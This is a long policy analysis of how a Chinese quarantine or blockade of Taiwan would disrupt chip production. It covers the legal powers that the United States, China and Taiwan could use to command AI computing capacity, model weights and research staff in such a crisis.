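| China's action | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan stays in its own waters | 13 percent of ships get through; nobody dies |
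| Coast guard boards ships | Taiwan's military attacks the boarders | China loses hundreds of vessels; electricity falls to 61 percent, and life is back to normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan stays in its own waters | Taiwan loses 387 merchant ships; electricity falls to about 30 percent by week 8 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | Electricity falls to a third by week 10; 2,256 people die on Taiwan's side and 206 on China's |
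| Submarines and mines | American forces fight near Taiwan | Electricity stays at peacetime levels |
| Wider war | Wider war | 20,529 people die on the American and Taiwanese side and 13,515 on China's |

When Taiwan responded cautiously, China could put pressure on it just by boarding ships. In one war game, Taiwan's players gathered seven gas tankers to sail together. China seized five of them, and caught the other two as they were leaving.

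In the remaining five games, outside experts chose how far to escalate. They included retired generals and admirals, former officials and scholars, but nobody from China. Two of these games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In most of the others, players answered each step with a small one of their own. These results don't give a probability of war, because five games is a tiny sample and the instructions told players to make the most effective move rather than predict what a real government would do. But the players escalated despite their reluctance, which suggests that a blockade might not stay limited.

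Cancian's team also estimated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan. In their model, chip plants get priority for electricity until power is so short that people's health and safety are at risk.

- **Week 3.** Gas has run out and electricity is down to 73 percent. Chip plants run as before, while most other factories are at half speed.
- **Week 9.** Coal has run out too, and electricity is down to 24 percent. Virtually all manufacturing stops, including chips.
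- **Week 21.** Oil is gone, and only emergency services have reliable power.

Better preparation, such as compulsory energy saving and two more weeks of fuel, would delay all this by about three weeks. The model also includes power from Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which shut down in May 2025. The plant supplied about 6 percent of the island's electricity, so the figure for week 9 would now be nearer 18 percent. *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (Defense News, 2025) reports that all manufacturing stops at 20 percent.

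### Where the fabs are exposed

Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy. Nearly half its electricity comes from gas, which is the hardest fuel to store. Hsiao and Glaser (2026), in *Taiwan's Push for Societal Resilience*, put stocks at 12 to 14 days of gas, 40 to 42 days of coal and about 146 days of oil. The law requires at least 11 days of gas, rising to 14 in 2027. The oil stock is less useful than its size suggests, because Taiwan's power stations burn very little oil.

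How long Taiwan's electricity would last depends mostly on how soon the government cuts off industry. Tseng Wen-sheng, the chairman of the state power company, says households and government use only a third of the electricity. If so, shutting all industry on the first day would make 40 days of reserves last 120. By other figures, industry uses just over 55 percent, and the same reserves would last about 89 days. People in Taiwan also disagree about the 40-day figure. Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* quotes a legislator's adviser who thinks the island would not last a month and an expert who expects at least 40 days.

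Chipmakers are among the companies that would have to shut down. Closing them too early would be economically and politically "suicidal," a word Hsiao and Glaser quote, and waiting too long would waste fuel. The choice would be easier in an invasion, because trade would stop anyway. In a quarantine, Beijing could leave everyone unsure how long it would last. Existing rules limit cuts to 15 percent of industrial use. The president could order deeper cuts by emergency decree, but a polarized legislature would have to ratify the decree within ten days.

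Fabs also need imported chemicals, gases and spare parts. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, design software from the United States, South Korea and Europe, and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that fabs use to print circuits, from Japan. It argues that this dependence on foreign suppliers deters an invasion, since China could capture the fabs but not keep them running. That seems right for an invasion, but it is much less reassuring in a blockade, when Beijing would only need to stop deliveries to halt production.

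China can also withhold materials from Taiwan without deploying ships. The Institute for the Study of War, citing Nikkei Asia, reported in August 2026 that Chinese customs was slowing shipments of germanium and quartz products to Taiwan and asking suppliers who their customers were. Makers of chip equipment already faced months-long delays.

None of these supplies is bulky, so most could arrive by plane. Cancian's team thinks chip production could continue under a sea blockade if the plants had priority for electricity and water, if planes could carry finished chips out, and if hazardous chemicals could come in on military aircraft or, with regulators' permission, on civilian ones. Flying in everything Taiwan needs isn't feasible, because it would take more than 860 flights a day by large cargo aircraft, according to a CSIS estimate reported by FlightGlobal. Chips would need only a tiny fraction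 of those flights. For the first two months, then, chip exports would depend more on open airports than on stored gas.

The 2026 war with Iran also exposed the weakness in Taiwan's fuel supplies, by disrupting shipments from the Gulf. Qatar is one of Taiwan's three main gas suppliers, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are two of its three main sources of crude oil. But the fabs kept running, and in December TSMC's chief executive told customers that he had no wafers to spare. Taiwan's ports were open, so it could bid for gas from Australia and the United States. The American players in Energy Siege counted on the same spare cargoes. If China had restricted shipping to Taiwan while the Gulf was short of tankers, those cargoes would have been much harder to find.

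### What China has practiced

China has rehearsed much of this in public. In May 2024, state media said that the "Kinmen model," meaning regular coast guard inspections around a Taiwanese island close to the mainland, could extend to "the entire Taiwan Strait," according to CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard*. During the Strait Thunder exercise in April 2025, the military practiced strikes on ports and energy sites while coast guard ships patrolled around the island. The stated aims of the Justice Mission exercise in late December 2025 included blockading key ports. During that exercise, the military fired rockets into waters close to Taiwan and disrupted its air traffic, the only route essential to chip exports.

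In June 2026 China's coast guard began permanent patrols as far as 200 nautical miles east of Taiwan. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that Beijing may have been reacting to talks between Japan and the Philippines over their sea boundary. The patrols cover the side from which help would reach Taiwan. In most of the CSIS games, supply ships sail through Japanese waters to Yonaguni, Japan's nearest island, and then dash about 70 miles to Taiwan. According to Infobae, Taiwan counted nearly 30 Chinese military aircraft nearby in November, hours after President Xi Jinping repeated that unification must happen.

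A two-day drill shows little about whether China could sustain a month-long quarantine. The coast guard would have to rotate crews, track hundreds of merchant ships and work with the navy, which CSIS considers far more complex than anything China has demonstrated.

### How likely each move is

CSIS judges a quarantine more likely than a blockade or an invasion in the near term. The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1*, from an Australian think tank that ran its own wargames, predicts that Xi will favor steps short of war if he wants to speed up unification. Hsiao and Glaser call an amphibious assault unlikely in the near term. Cancian's team does not claim that a blockade is likely.

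These are rankings, and turning them into percentages would imply precision nobody has. The best-known official date, 2027, comes from Admiral Davidson's testimony to Congress that Xi had told his military to be *ready* by then. Swift thinks the date gets too much attention, and he doubts it is useful to place each move at an exact point on a scale of likelihood, since so much depends on world events at the time.

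The ranking matters for the AI forecast because the likelier moves would do less damage to chip supplies. An invasion would almost certainly stop the fabs. A blockade would stop them after about two months if planes kept flying, and a short quarantine, the easiest trigger to imagine, might not stop them at all.

### The first 90 days

If China announced its customs rules, shipping companies stopped sailing to Taiwan, and no American convoy arrived, governments would face the decisions below, roughly in this order. Players in Energy Siege used the insurance, escort and export measures. The timing of the rest is a guess, based on tools that officials have used or threatened to use since 2020.

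| Decision | Likely start | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insure ships that still sail to Taiwan | Week 1 | Public money |
| Call in labs and cloud companies | Week 1 | An invitation |
| Count chip stocks and computing capacity | Weeks 1–2 | A questionnaire, with the Defense Production Act behind it |
| Put existing military orders first | Weeks 2–4 | Priority ratings on government contracts |
| Tighten export rules | Weeks 2–4 | Commerce Department rules |
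| Escort gas tankers | Weeks 2–4 | The president's order, and a risk of fighting |
| Bring out chip engineers | Weeks 3–8 | Visas, open airports and Taiwan's consent |
| Allocate computing time | After week 9, if at all | Formal findings by the president |

Not one of these needs a declaration of war.

Hoarding would begin before any official acted, because buyers would expect a shortage. Cloud companies would try to buy every finished AI chip, and labs would try to lock in long leases on data centers. The Taiwan team in Energy Siege planned to warn its main customers that chips might run short, to get foreign governments' attention, but the warning would also give those customers a reason to stock up. By the second week, officials in Washington would want to know who held what, as Gina Raimondo did in 2021.

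Prioritizing existing orders would be of limited use. Wafers take about three months to make, so if the power failed in week 9 of the crisis, every chip that had left Taiwan would have come from a wafer TSMC started before it began, and no new order would have been filled. Each wafer also carries one customer's design, so officials could not turn a phone processor into an AI chip. They could only decide which dies were packaged first and who bought the finished chips.

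Taiwan would make the first real allocation decisions by choosing which fabs kept their electricity. In Energy Siege, the Taiwanese players expected to be preparing to shut down export industries by day 7, much earlier than in the CSIS model. The American team prioritized sending gas for chip production, and some participants thought Washington might arrange this through a private deal that sidelined Taipei. A government that supplied the gas would probably want a say in whose chips the fabs made.

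In the exercise, American officials moved to cut China off from more advanced chips, while Taiwan tightened its own chip exports to China. A shortage would also tempt Washington to hold back AI chips bound for data centers in Europe or the Gulf, as it held back exports of masks and gloves in April 2020. American cloud companies with data centers abroad would be among the first to object.

Moving TSMC's engineers out of Taiwan would be delicate. The company's Arizona plants could use experienced people, but the fabs in Taiwan could not run without them. In a quarantine, Taiwan's government would be trying to persuade the public that life was normal, and a mass departure of engineers would quickly undermine that effort. Quiet transfers and early visas for engineers' families are more plausible than an evacuation.

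The talks with labs would probably be friendly at first. The China team attacked Taiwan's power grid or fuel logistics with cyber operations in every Energy Siege scenario, so American officials would want the best available models for cyber defense. Anthropic was willing to help with that even during its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials might also ask cloud companies to reserve some computing capacity for the military.

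### Would this bring controls on AI?

The best argument for expecting delay is that few chips would be missing within 90 days. If planes kept flying and the fabs stopped in week 9, Taiwan would lose about five of thirteen weeks of production. American data centers would still be installing chips made before the crisis, so officials would struggle to show that AI chips were scarce enough for the government to ration them.

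They would also be hoping for a settlement. Cancian's team recommends preparing ways for Beijing to claim success and lift the blockade, and suggests that military action could wait a week or two while allies organize. An order to ration computing power would undercut that approach, because Beijing and investors would take it as a sign that Washington expected a long war. Allies would also hesitate. On the CSIS panel, the analyst Jennifer Kavanagh doubted that countries whose ships only had to take a longer route would see a threat to their existence, which would make a coalition hard to build.

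Energy Siege provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. The American players in its game considered freezing Chinese companies' assets, restricting aircraft engines and acting against Chinese apps such as DeepSeek's, but Singleton and colleagues list no move by these players to control American labs or data centers. The evidence is weak because the organizers designed the game around gas and electricity, and a player with a background in AI might have raised the subject.

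The case for early action starts with the same uncertainty, because nobody in Washington could be sure that a quarantine would not escalate. Military planners would have to prepare for war while diplomats worked on a settlement, and they would want to reserve secure computing capacity before other buyers leased it. If officials waited until the shortage was visible, the spare capacity would be gone and they would have to take capacity from someone already using it.

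Fear of China could also push politicians to act. A cutoff of a few months would barely change the American lead in chips, but they might act before working that out. Labs that wanted first claim on the remaining supply would have good reason to encourage that fear.

The arguments for delay look stronger than the arguments for action on allocation and seizure, but weaker on milder steps. In a quarantine lasting a few weeks, the government would probably demand information, give some military contracts priority ratings and hold back some exports, with little effect on most labs. Allocating computing time becomes plausible only if a blockade outlasts Taiwan's coal reserves or shooting starts.

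American naval escorts are the most likely trigger for shooting. The planners in Energy Siege thought convoys were feasible and would probably derail China's campaign if they came early, but warned that Chinese and American ships operating close together could collide. The president might send convoys to keep the fabs running and avoid a chip shortage. If a collision killed American sailors, he would face a war within hours, and his officials would already have a list of who owned the country's AI chips.

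## US emergency powers in a war, from first orders to seizure

If a naval escort off Taiwan ended in shooting, the president could give orders to American companies without a new law. Executive Order 13603, from 2012, delegates most of the president's powers under the Defense Production Act (DPA) to cabinet departments, so an official could send a cloud company a rated order on the first day. The president also has stronger powers, some from 1916 and 1917, but would probably leave them until later because they carry more legal and political risk.

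The sequence below is a guess. The triggers and limits come from the statutes and the rules under them.

| Power | Trigger | Main target | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated orders | A national defense purpose | Lab or cloud owner | Mostly things the company already sells |
| Export and transaction controls | A Commerce Department rule, or a declared emergency over a foreign threat | Chipmaker or cloud owner | There must be a foreign party |
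| Voluntary agreements | A finding of a possible threat to national defense | Rival labs and cloud owners together | Nobody has to join |
| Title III money | A finding that industry won't supply enough without help | Chipmaker | New plants take years |
| Allocation | Findings of scarcity and hardship | Cloud owner | Officials must divide the burden fairly |
| Secrecy orders | A patent application that looks dangerous to publish | Lab or chip designer | Trade secrets are outside the law |
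| Seizure under the draft law | A company's failure to fill a mandatory military order | Chipmaker | Covers goods, not clearly services |
| Seizure under the war statutes | War, or in one law the imminent threat of it | Chipmaker | Congress wrote them for factories |

The government could place rated orders before any American was fighting. The definition of national defense that the Congressional Research Service quotes includes military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation, so an order for software to protect Taiwan's power grid would probably qualify during a quarantine.

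### A rated order for computing time

In this invented example, a cloud company has a data center in Ohio with 100,000 AI chips, all in use. A lab rents 60,000, commercial customers rent 30,000, and 10,000 do Pentagon work under an earlier rated order. On Monday, March 1, 2027, the Pentagon orders the use of 25,000 chips for 90 days, starting on April 1. The procedure follows a guide that the Department of Commerce (2025) published in December 2025. eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, the online text of the rules, shows that officials changed some of them in July 2026, so a few details may be out of date.

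1. *Check the paperwork.* A rated order needs a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying that it is for national defense use. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 11.6* sets two priority levels. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. This one is DO. If any of the four elements were missing, the company would have an ordinary order and no legal protection for pushing other customers aside.

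2. *Reply.* The company has 15 working days to answer a DO order, which gives it until March 22. For a DX order it would have 10, until March 15. It can't refuse because unrated customers have filled the data center. But it must reject a date that it cannot meet and offer the earliest one it can. If secure network connections would take until May, it has to turn down April 1 and offer May.

3. *Move other customers.* The existing DO order has equal rank, so the 25,000 chips have to come from the 90,000 that unrated customers use. Nothing in the guide determines which of those customers loses out. If the company cuts them all in proportion, the lab drops from 60,000 chips to 43,333 and the commercial customers from 30,000 to 21,667. It could also take all 25,000 from the lab, leaving it with 35,000. A cloud company that ran a competing lab might like that option.

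4. *Pass the rating on.* If the company needs parts or services from American suppliers to fill the order, it must place rated orders with them too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) exempts purchases under $125,000. Had the Pentagon sent its order to the lab instead, the lab would have had to place a rated order with the cloud company for the chips.

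5. *Get paid.* At $4 per chip-hour, 25,000 chips running for 90 days cost $216 million, more than any of the four labs' 2025 contracts with the Pentagon. The Pentagon pays from money that Congress has appropriated. The company can't charge it more than it would charge a comparable customer, and the government owes nothing to the customers who lost their chips.

6. *Defend the lawsuits.* If the lab sues for its missing computing time, the company can rely on the DPA's immunity for people who comply with orders. This immunity doesn't cover every cost. In 1996, in a case about makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court found that the same section protects companies from liability but does not make the government reimburse them for settlements.

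In April, after American ships have come under attack, the Pentagon sends a DX order for 70,000 chips. The company has 10 working days to answer it, and the work starts on May 3.

| Chips used by | Before | From April 1 | From May 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX order | 0 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Earlier DO order | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New DO order | 0 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Lab | 60,000 | 43,333 | 0 |
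| Commercial customers | 30,000 | 21,667 | 0 |

Two DO orders now compete for 30,000 chips, and the one due first gets its full share. The lab loses everything it rented, although no official has made a decision about the lab. In practice, the company would probably ask the Commerce Department to settle the conflict, which the rules allow.

The deadlines could be shorter, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets an emergency preparedness order set its own time for a reply. A parallel rule for the emergency agency FEMA, reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows as little as six hours. This faster procedure is for disasters and civil defense, so it would suit a cyberattack on American power stations better than a military operation near Taiwan.

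### Which companies could refuse

The rules let a company refuse a rated order for several reasons. One that matters a great deal for AI is an exception for items a supplier makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years, according to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) from SkyWater Technology, an American chip foundry. If the supplier has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its output that it sold, whichever is greater, according to rule text posted by FEMA.

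If the Ohio company had used 60,000 chips for its own lab and rented out 40,000, it could probably stop accepting rated orders at 40,000. A company that kept every chip for its own products could refuse rated orders altogether. xAI gave up that argument for a large part of its capacity when it rented data centers to Anthropic. The same exception might protect a model that a lab uses only internally, which would make a lab that never released its best model harder to reach with rated orders than one that sold it. Officials unwilling to accept these limits would have to use allocation instead.

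A company can also refuse a rated order from a private contractor that makes the same item or performs the same service. A cloud company with a big defense contract therefore couldn't use its priority rating to take chips from a rival cloud.

The rating system has no force outside the United States, which is a serious gap for AI chips. The Pentagon has agreements with some governments under which each side asks its companies to help fill the other's urgent defense orders. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added nine countries to its list of these countries, including Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan.

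### Exports, agreements and money

A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department tighten export rules without a declared emergency. The department would probably act first on chips, but the same rules can affect a lab's staff, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A lab might need a license before one of its Chinese researchers could see certain designs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would also have controlled exports of unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

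The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 goes further. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from abroad, the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. He could stop a cloud company from renting chips to a Chinese customer, or freeze a Chinese investor's stake in a data center. The act would give him little power over a contract between an American lab and an American cloud company. It also exempts "informational materials," and a company that published its model weights would argue that they qualify.

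If the United States were in armed hostilities, the same law would let the president confiscate the property of foreigners who took part. The first AI chips the government confiscated might therefore be Chinese-owned chips in American data centers.

A voluntary agreement would be a gentler start for American companies. Competing labs and cloud companies could meet with officials, compare their spare capacity and decide who would serve the military. FEMA made agreements of this kind with medical suppliers during the pandemic. Such coordination would normally invite an antitrust case. A company that breaks a contract mainly because of such an agreement also gets a defense in court. But a lab that objected to the military's plans could stay out, because the agreement would give the government no power to compel it.

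Money under Title III would go mostly to chipmakers and packaging plants. Spending more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies for a single shortfall normally requires an act of Congress. The president can waive that requirement in a declared emergency, or to prevent a shortage that would severely impair national defense. Presidents have done so fairly regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service. Recipients must be in the United States or Canada or, in some circumstances, Australia or Britain. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary might qualify, but TSMC's plants in Taiwan could not.

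The government can also use Title III to buy part of a company, although the statute doesn't mention buying shares. In July 2025 the Pentagon used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, putting the Pentagon on course to become the largest shareholder. If a stock market crash left an AI lab short of cash, the lab could agree to a similar deal, which would give Washington influence over it.

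The money would increase chip production far too slowly to affect the first year of a war. When Trump used the DPA in October 2026 to spend $150 million on fuel production, a market expert told CBS News (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*) that the spending might speed up some refinery projects but would bring no short-term benefit, because bringing units back takes months. Building a new chip packaging plant would take longer than bringing a refinery unit back.

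### Allocation

Rated orders only help a customer that has placed an order. Officials would need allocation powers to keep chips free for work the Pentagon can't yet describe, or to guarantee hospitals a share of computing time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) extended allocation to services and facilities as well as materials.

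The regulation allows three types of order. In the Ohio data center, a set-aside could require the company to reserve 20,000 chips for rated orders it had not yet received. A directive could forbid the company to use any chips for ranking advertisements. An allotment could limit the lab to 30,000 chips for training.

Title I requires the president to make two findings, one on scarcity and one on civilian hardship, before controlling the general distribution of a good in the civilian market. Scarcity would be easy to show for AI chips once Taiwan's plants had stopped. Officials might struggle to show hardship for civilian buyers in the first months, when the Pentagon could rent what it wanted from chips already running. A court would probably not second-guess either finding during a war.

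The Commerce Department's policy may restrain officials more. It lets them allocate only when priority ratings are not enough or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. They cannot ration at the retail level, so they could not limit how many questions an ordinary user asks a chatbot. They must also spread the burden fairly, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market, so a lab that lost most of its chips while its rivals kept theirs would have good grounds to complain.

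The government is also not well organized for this. FEMA admitted that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage the DPA in the pandemic, and the committee meant to coordinate Title I has never had the executive director that Congress originally called for. The Energy Department would control priority over a data center's electricity, so two departments would have to agree before an order to one data center made sense.

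### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office issue an order forbidding publication of a patent application if a defense agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. In peacetime, the office reviews each order every year. An order issued during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends. Inventors can claim compensation for damage caused by an order.

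A secrecy order on a patent application would work on a new chip design, because chip companies rely on patents. It would do much less to an AI lab, which can keep its training methods secret and never apply for a patent. Officials also can't simply classify a lab's private research, because the executive order on classified information covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. They could classify work done under a government contract, so a lab that accepted wartime research contracts would bring some of its research under secrecy rules.

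### Taking the plant

Three old statutes allow the government to take over a factory. All of them require it to pay.

The draft law of 1948, which Truman did not use against the steel companies, applies even in peacetime. It covers orders for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. The government can take a company's plant if the company refuses such an order, fails to put it first, or won't sell at a price that officials consider reasonable. A 1916 law, now part of Title 10, has a similar procedure for plants that can make arms or other necessary military supplies, but only during a war or when one is imminent. During a war, a 1917 law lets the president requisition factories that make ships or war material, even if their owners haven't refused an order.

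Congress has not declared war since 1942. In an undeclared war over Taiwan, a company could argue that the 1917 law did not apply, and the government would probably prefer the draft law to avoid that question.

All of these laws suit Intel or TSMC's Arizona plants much better than they suit an AI lab. The draft law, for example, refers to "articles or materials," which clearly includes chips but may not include the answers a data center produces. A cloud company that refused a rated order for computing time under the DPA would face a court order and, for a willful violation, a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. It might not face seizure, because the DPA has no seizure power and the laws that allow seizure may not cover computing.

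The Communications Act of 1934 is another possible route. It lets the president take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. That seems to cover a data center's network links but not its processors. Without authority from any of these statutes, the president would be in roughly the position Truman was in when he lost the *Youngstown* case.

The old laws are also useful because they do not expire when the DPA does. On January 8, 1991, when most of the DPA had lapsed and the bombing of Iraq was about a week away, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which relied on these three statutes to keep military orders ahead of civilian ones. The Federal Register (2005) listed them among the legal bases for Commerce's priority rules, and eCFR's *Transportation Priorities and Allocation System* cited two of them and the 1991 order in July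 2026.

The DPA lapsed again in October and November 2025, and could lapse once more after December 11, 2026. If it does, the Pentagon could probably keep its priority for missiles and chips, but its claim to computing time would be much weaker because computing time is a service.

### What courts have not decided

**Computing time** is the easiest thing for the government to command. Title I covers services and facilities, cloud companies already sell computing by the hour, and a judge could check a company's records to see whether it had obeyed. No court has approved such an order, but a company would have few good arguments against one for capacity it already rents out.

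**Model weights** would be harder for the government to order. Most customers buy a model's answers and never receive its weights, so a lab could reject an order for the weights as an item it does not supply. That argument would be weaker for a lab that had already installed a model on systems it could not reach, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The government might reply that the DPA's definition of materials includes some technical information. Even if it won, it could owe the lab an enormous sum. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation, and the weights are a large part of what investors pay for when they buy shares in a lab.

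Officials would find it easier to restrict AI research than to direct it. A directive could ban training runs above a certain size or reserve chips for cyber defense, and inspectors could verify both. An order to train a model with particular abilities raises the problems that Anthropic's lawyers would have raised in February 2026, including compelled speech.

**Staff** are the least exposed. Title I of the DPA lets the president require companies to accept contracts "other than contracts of employment," so he can't order researchers to work for a lab, and those who objected to an order could resign. Seizing the building would not change that. The government's power to draft people expired in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. The DPA also provides for a reserve of industry executives who can be called into government, but they volunteer for it.

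### Orders and laws written in advance

The government has already prepared some orders for a larger emergency. Executive Order 13603, which is public and in force, divides Title I powers among departments by subject and makes Commerce responsible for most industrial goods and services. Presidents since Eisenhower have also kept presidential emergency action documents, which are draft orders and proclamations for extreme situations. The government has not published any of the current ones, so the public doesn't know whether they mention AI or data centers.

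Draft laws are slightly better documented. In March 1983, Reagan administration officials briefed a House subcommittee on the Defense Resources Act, a bill that the president could send to Congress in an emergency such as a nuclear war. According to descriptions of the draft, it would have amended the Defense Production Act and let the government seize industrial plants, control prices and censor communications entering or leaving the country. Congress could have changed or rejected the bill. It is unclear whether officials still keep an updated version.

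The 1983 draft suggests that its drafters thought existing law was not enough for a war on that scale. They planned to ask Congress for a seizure power much like the one Congress let lapse in 1953. A new draft could name computing capacity and model weights. The president would have to get the bill through a Congress that the other party will control from January 2027, but after a Chinese attack on American ships, passage might take only days.

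## Mobilization laws in China, Taiwan and allied countries

American rated orders have no legal force abroad, but the machines, memory and wafers needed to make AI chips come from companies in several other countries. In a crisis over Taiwan, most of those countries' governments would be using emergency powers in the same weeks to keep supplies at home. If South Korea held back memory, Taiwan could finish fewer processors, and if Taiwan then kept some of those for itself, the US government would have fewer to allocate.

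### China's mobilization law

China's National Defense Mobilization Law dates from 2010, and a revised version took effect on October 1, 2026. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), it is meant to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities" when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests are under threat. An official in Taiwan described it to the Taipei Times (2026) as preparation for unification by force.

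NPC Observer's *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026) contains the full April draft. Under the draft, the legislature's standing committee decides on general or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can start taking measures while reporting to the committee. The final law has two more articles than the draft, so some details may have changed.

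The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) concludes from the phrase "direct threat" that Beijing could probably now use its mobilization law short of war, though the 2010 version already contained that phrase. The newer phrase is "development interests," which is vague enough to cover an American ban on chip sales. Beijing might still avoid using the law in a quarantine of Taiwan, because a mobilization order would undermine its claim that the coast guard was only checking customs papers.

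Under the draft, once mobilization began, Chinese AI companies that supply military contractors would have to put those contractors first, and the supplies covered include technology, data and software. This resembles an American rated order, though it is unsettled whether model weights count under American law. Local governments could requisition equipment and premises when state reserves ran short. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 would owe defense service, which includes supporting military operations, and officials could call on people with special technical skills at any age. Beijing would therefore have a fairly clear legal basis for ordering an AI researcher to work for the army, whereas an American president cannot order one to work for a lab.

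Under requisition the state uses property and returns it, while under expropriation it takes ownership. The draft of China's National Defense Mobilization Law mentioned only requisition, but the final law allows both when reserves fall short, according to CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*. The Institute for the Study of War sees this as a move toward more permanent control. The change is smaller than it looks because the 2020 defense law already allowed expropriation for mobilization, with compensation for direct losses (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020).

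The draft law does not mention AI developers in its list of industries that owe defense service or in its rules on priority supply. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* nevertheless concludes that a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 is legally an asset the state can mobilize. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a model is software and the final law adds a clause on advanced technologies.

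The law might also reach foreign companies. A Taiwanese security analyst quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* called it "a blank check" covering any company that operates in China. TSMC has a plant in Nanjing, Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi, so Beijing could take over chip production from companies the United States also relies on.

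Mobilization laws do not guarantee that a government will get the production it needs. Domino Theory cites Chinese researchers who estimate that China's drone industry, which makes about 70 percent of the world's drones, could meet only 60 percent of wartime needs. A Beijing think tank attributes the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian companies, which officials would first have to find and organize.

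### Controls on Chinese labs in peacetime

Beijing has been tightening control over AI companies without invoking the mobilization law. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials chose people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that month allowed officials to impose exit bans on people they consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

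Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the deal and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

China's Commerce Ministry has also consulted companies about keeping their technology in the country. According to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), the proposals include limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights, limiting transfers of training data abroad, and banning foreign foundries from making advanced Chinese-designed chips. Officials had not made a final decision as of July.

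In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia. Moonshot warned that losing this capacity could stretch its release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. Tencent was considering moving up to half its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, whose factories were already struggling to meet demand. TSMC had also suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers.

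Once a war cut off their remaining foreign computing capacity, Chinese labs would depend almost entirely on domestic chipmakers. Beijing would have little need to seize a lab, because it could decide which ones received new processors. It would probably also stop labs from publishing the weights of their best models, which Chinese labs have done far more freely than American ones.

Tighter wartime control of Chinese AI researchers would match the forecast, but it would be weaker evidence that war was the cause. China began restricting its researchers in peacetime because it feared that the United States would hire them or buy their companies. War would speed up a process that technological rivalry had already started.

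### Taiwan's permits and its newest processes

Taiwan's All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act of 2001 separates preparation from mobilization. In peacetime, ministries survey supplies and write plans, and since 2022 an agency in the Defense Ministry has coordinated the work. Mobilization begins only when the president issues an emergency decree, which the legislature must then ratify. An opposition majority could reject the decree, a check that China's leaders do not face.

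Politicians in Taiwan have resisted expanding the government's emergency powers. Hsiao and Glaser report that in 2020 the economics ministry tried to add "political and economic factors" to the grounds for rationing electricity, and opposition politicians objected. In 2023 the Defense Ministry withdrew a draft revision of the mobilization act within weeks, after critics attacked its provisions on students and the media. Officials have discussed their rationing plans only informally, and only with parts of industry, so a chip company might not learn its priority until a crisis had started.

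Export permits would be quicker to use. In October 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, announced plans to add AI servers and the most advanced chips to the list of controlled goods and to make unauthorized shipments to China a crime. At the time, prosecutors had to charge suspected smugglers under other laws. Kung linked the change to commitments in a trade deal with Washington and gave no date for it, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

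The plan targets China, but officials who can approve or refuse a shipment can also delay one to a friendly country. Taiwan took a similar step in September 2025, when it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there. It suspended the limits two days later.

Taiwan also keeps its newest manufacturing processes at home. Companies need approval for large investments abroad, and in late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule that requires TSMC's foreign fabs to stay two generations behind its best process in Taiwan. The earlier practice was to stay one generation behind. TSMC began making 2-nanometer chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2025. Two generations behind that is the 5-nanometer family, which includes the 4-nanometer process now running in Arizona.

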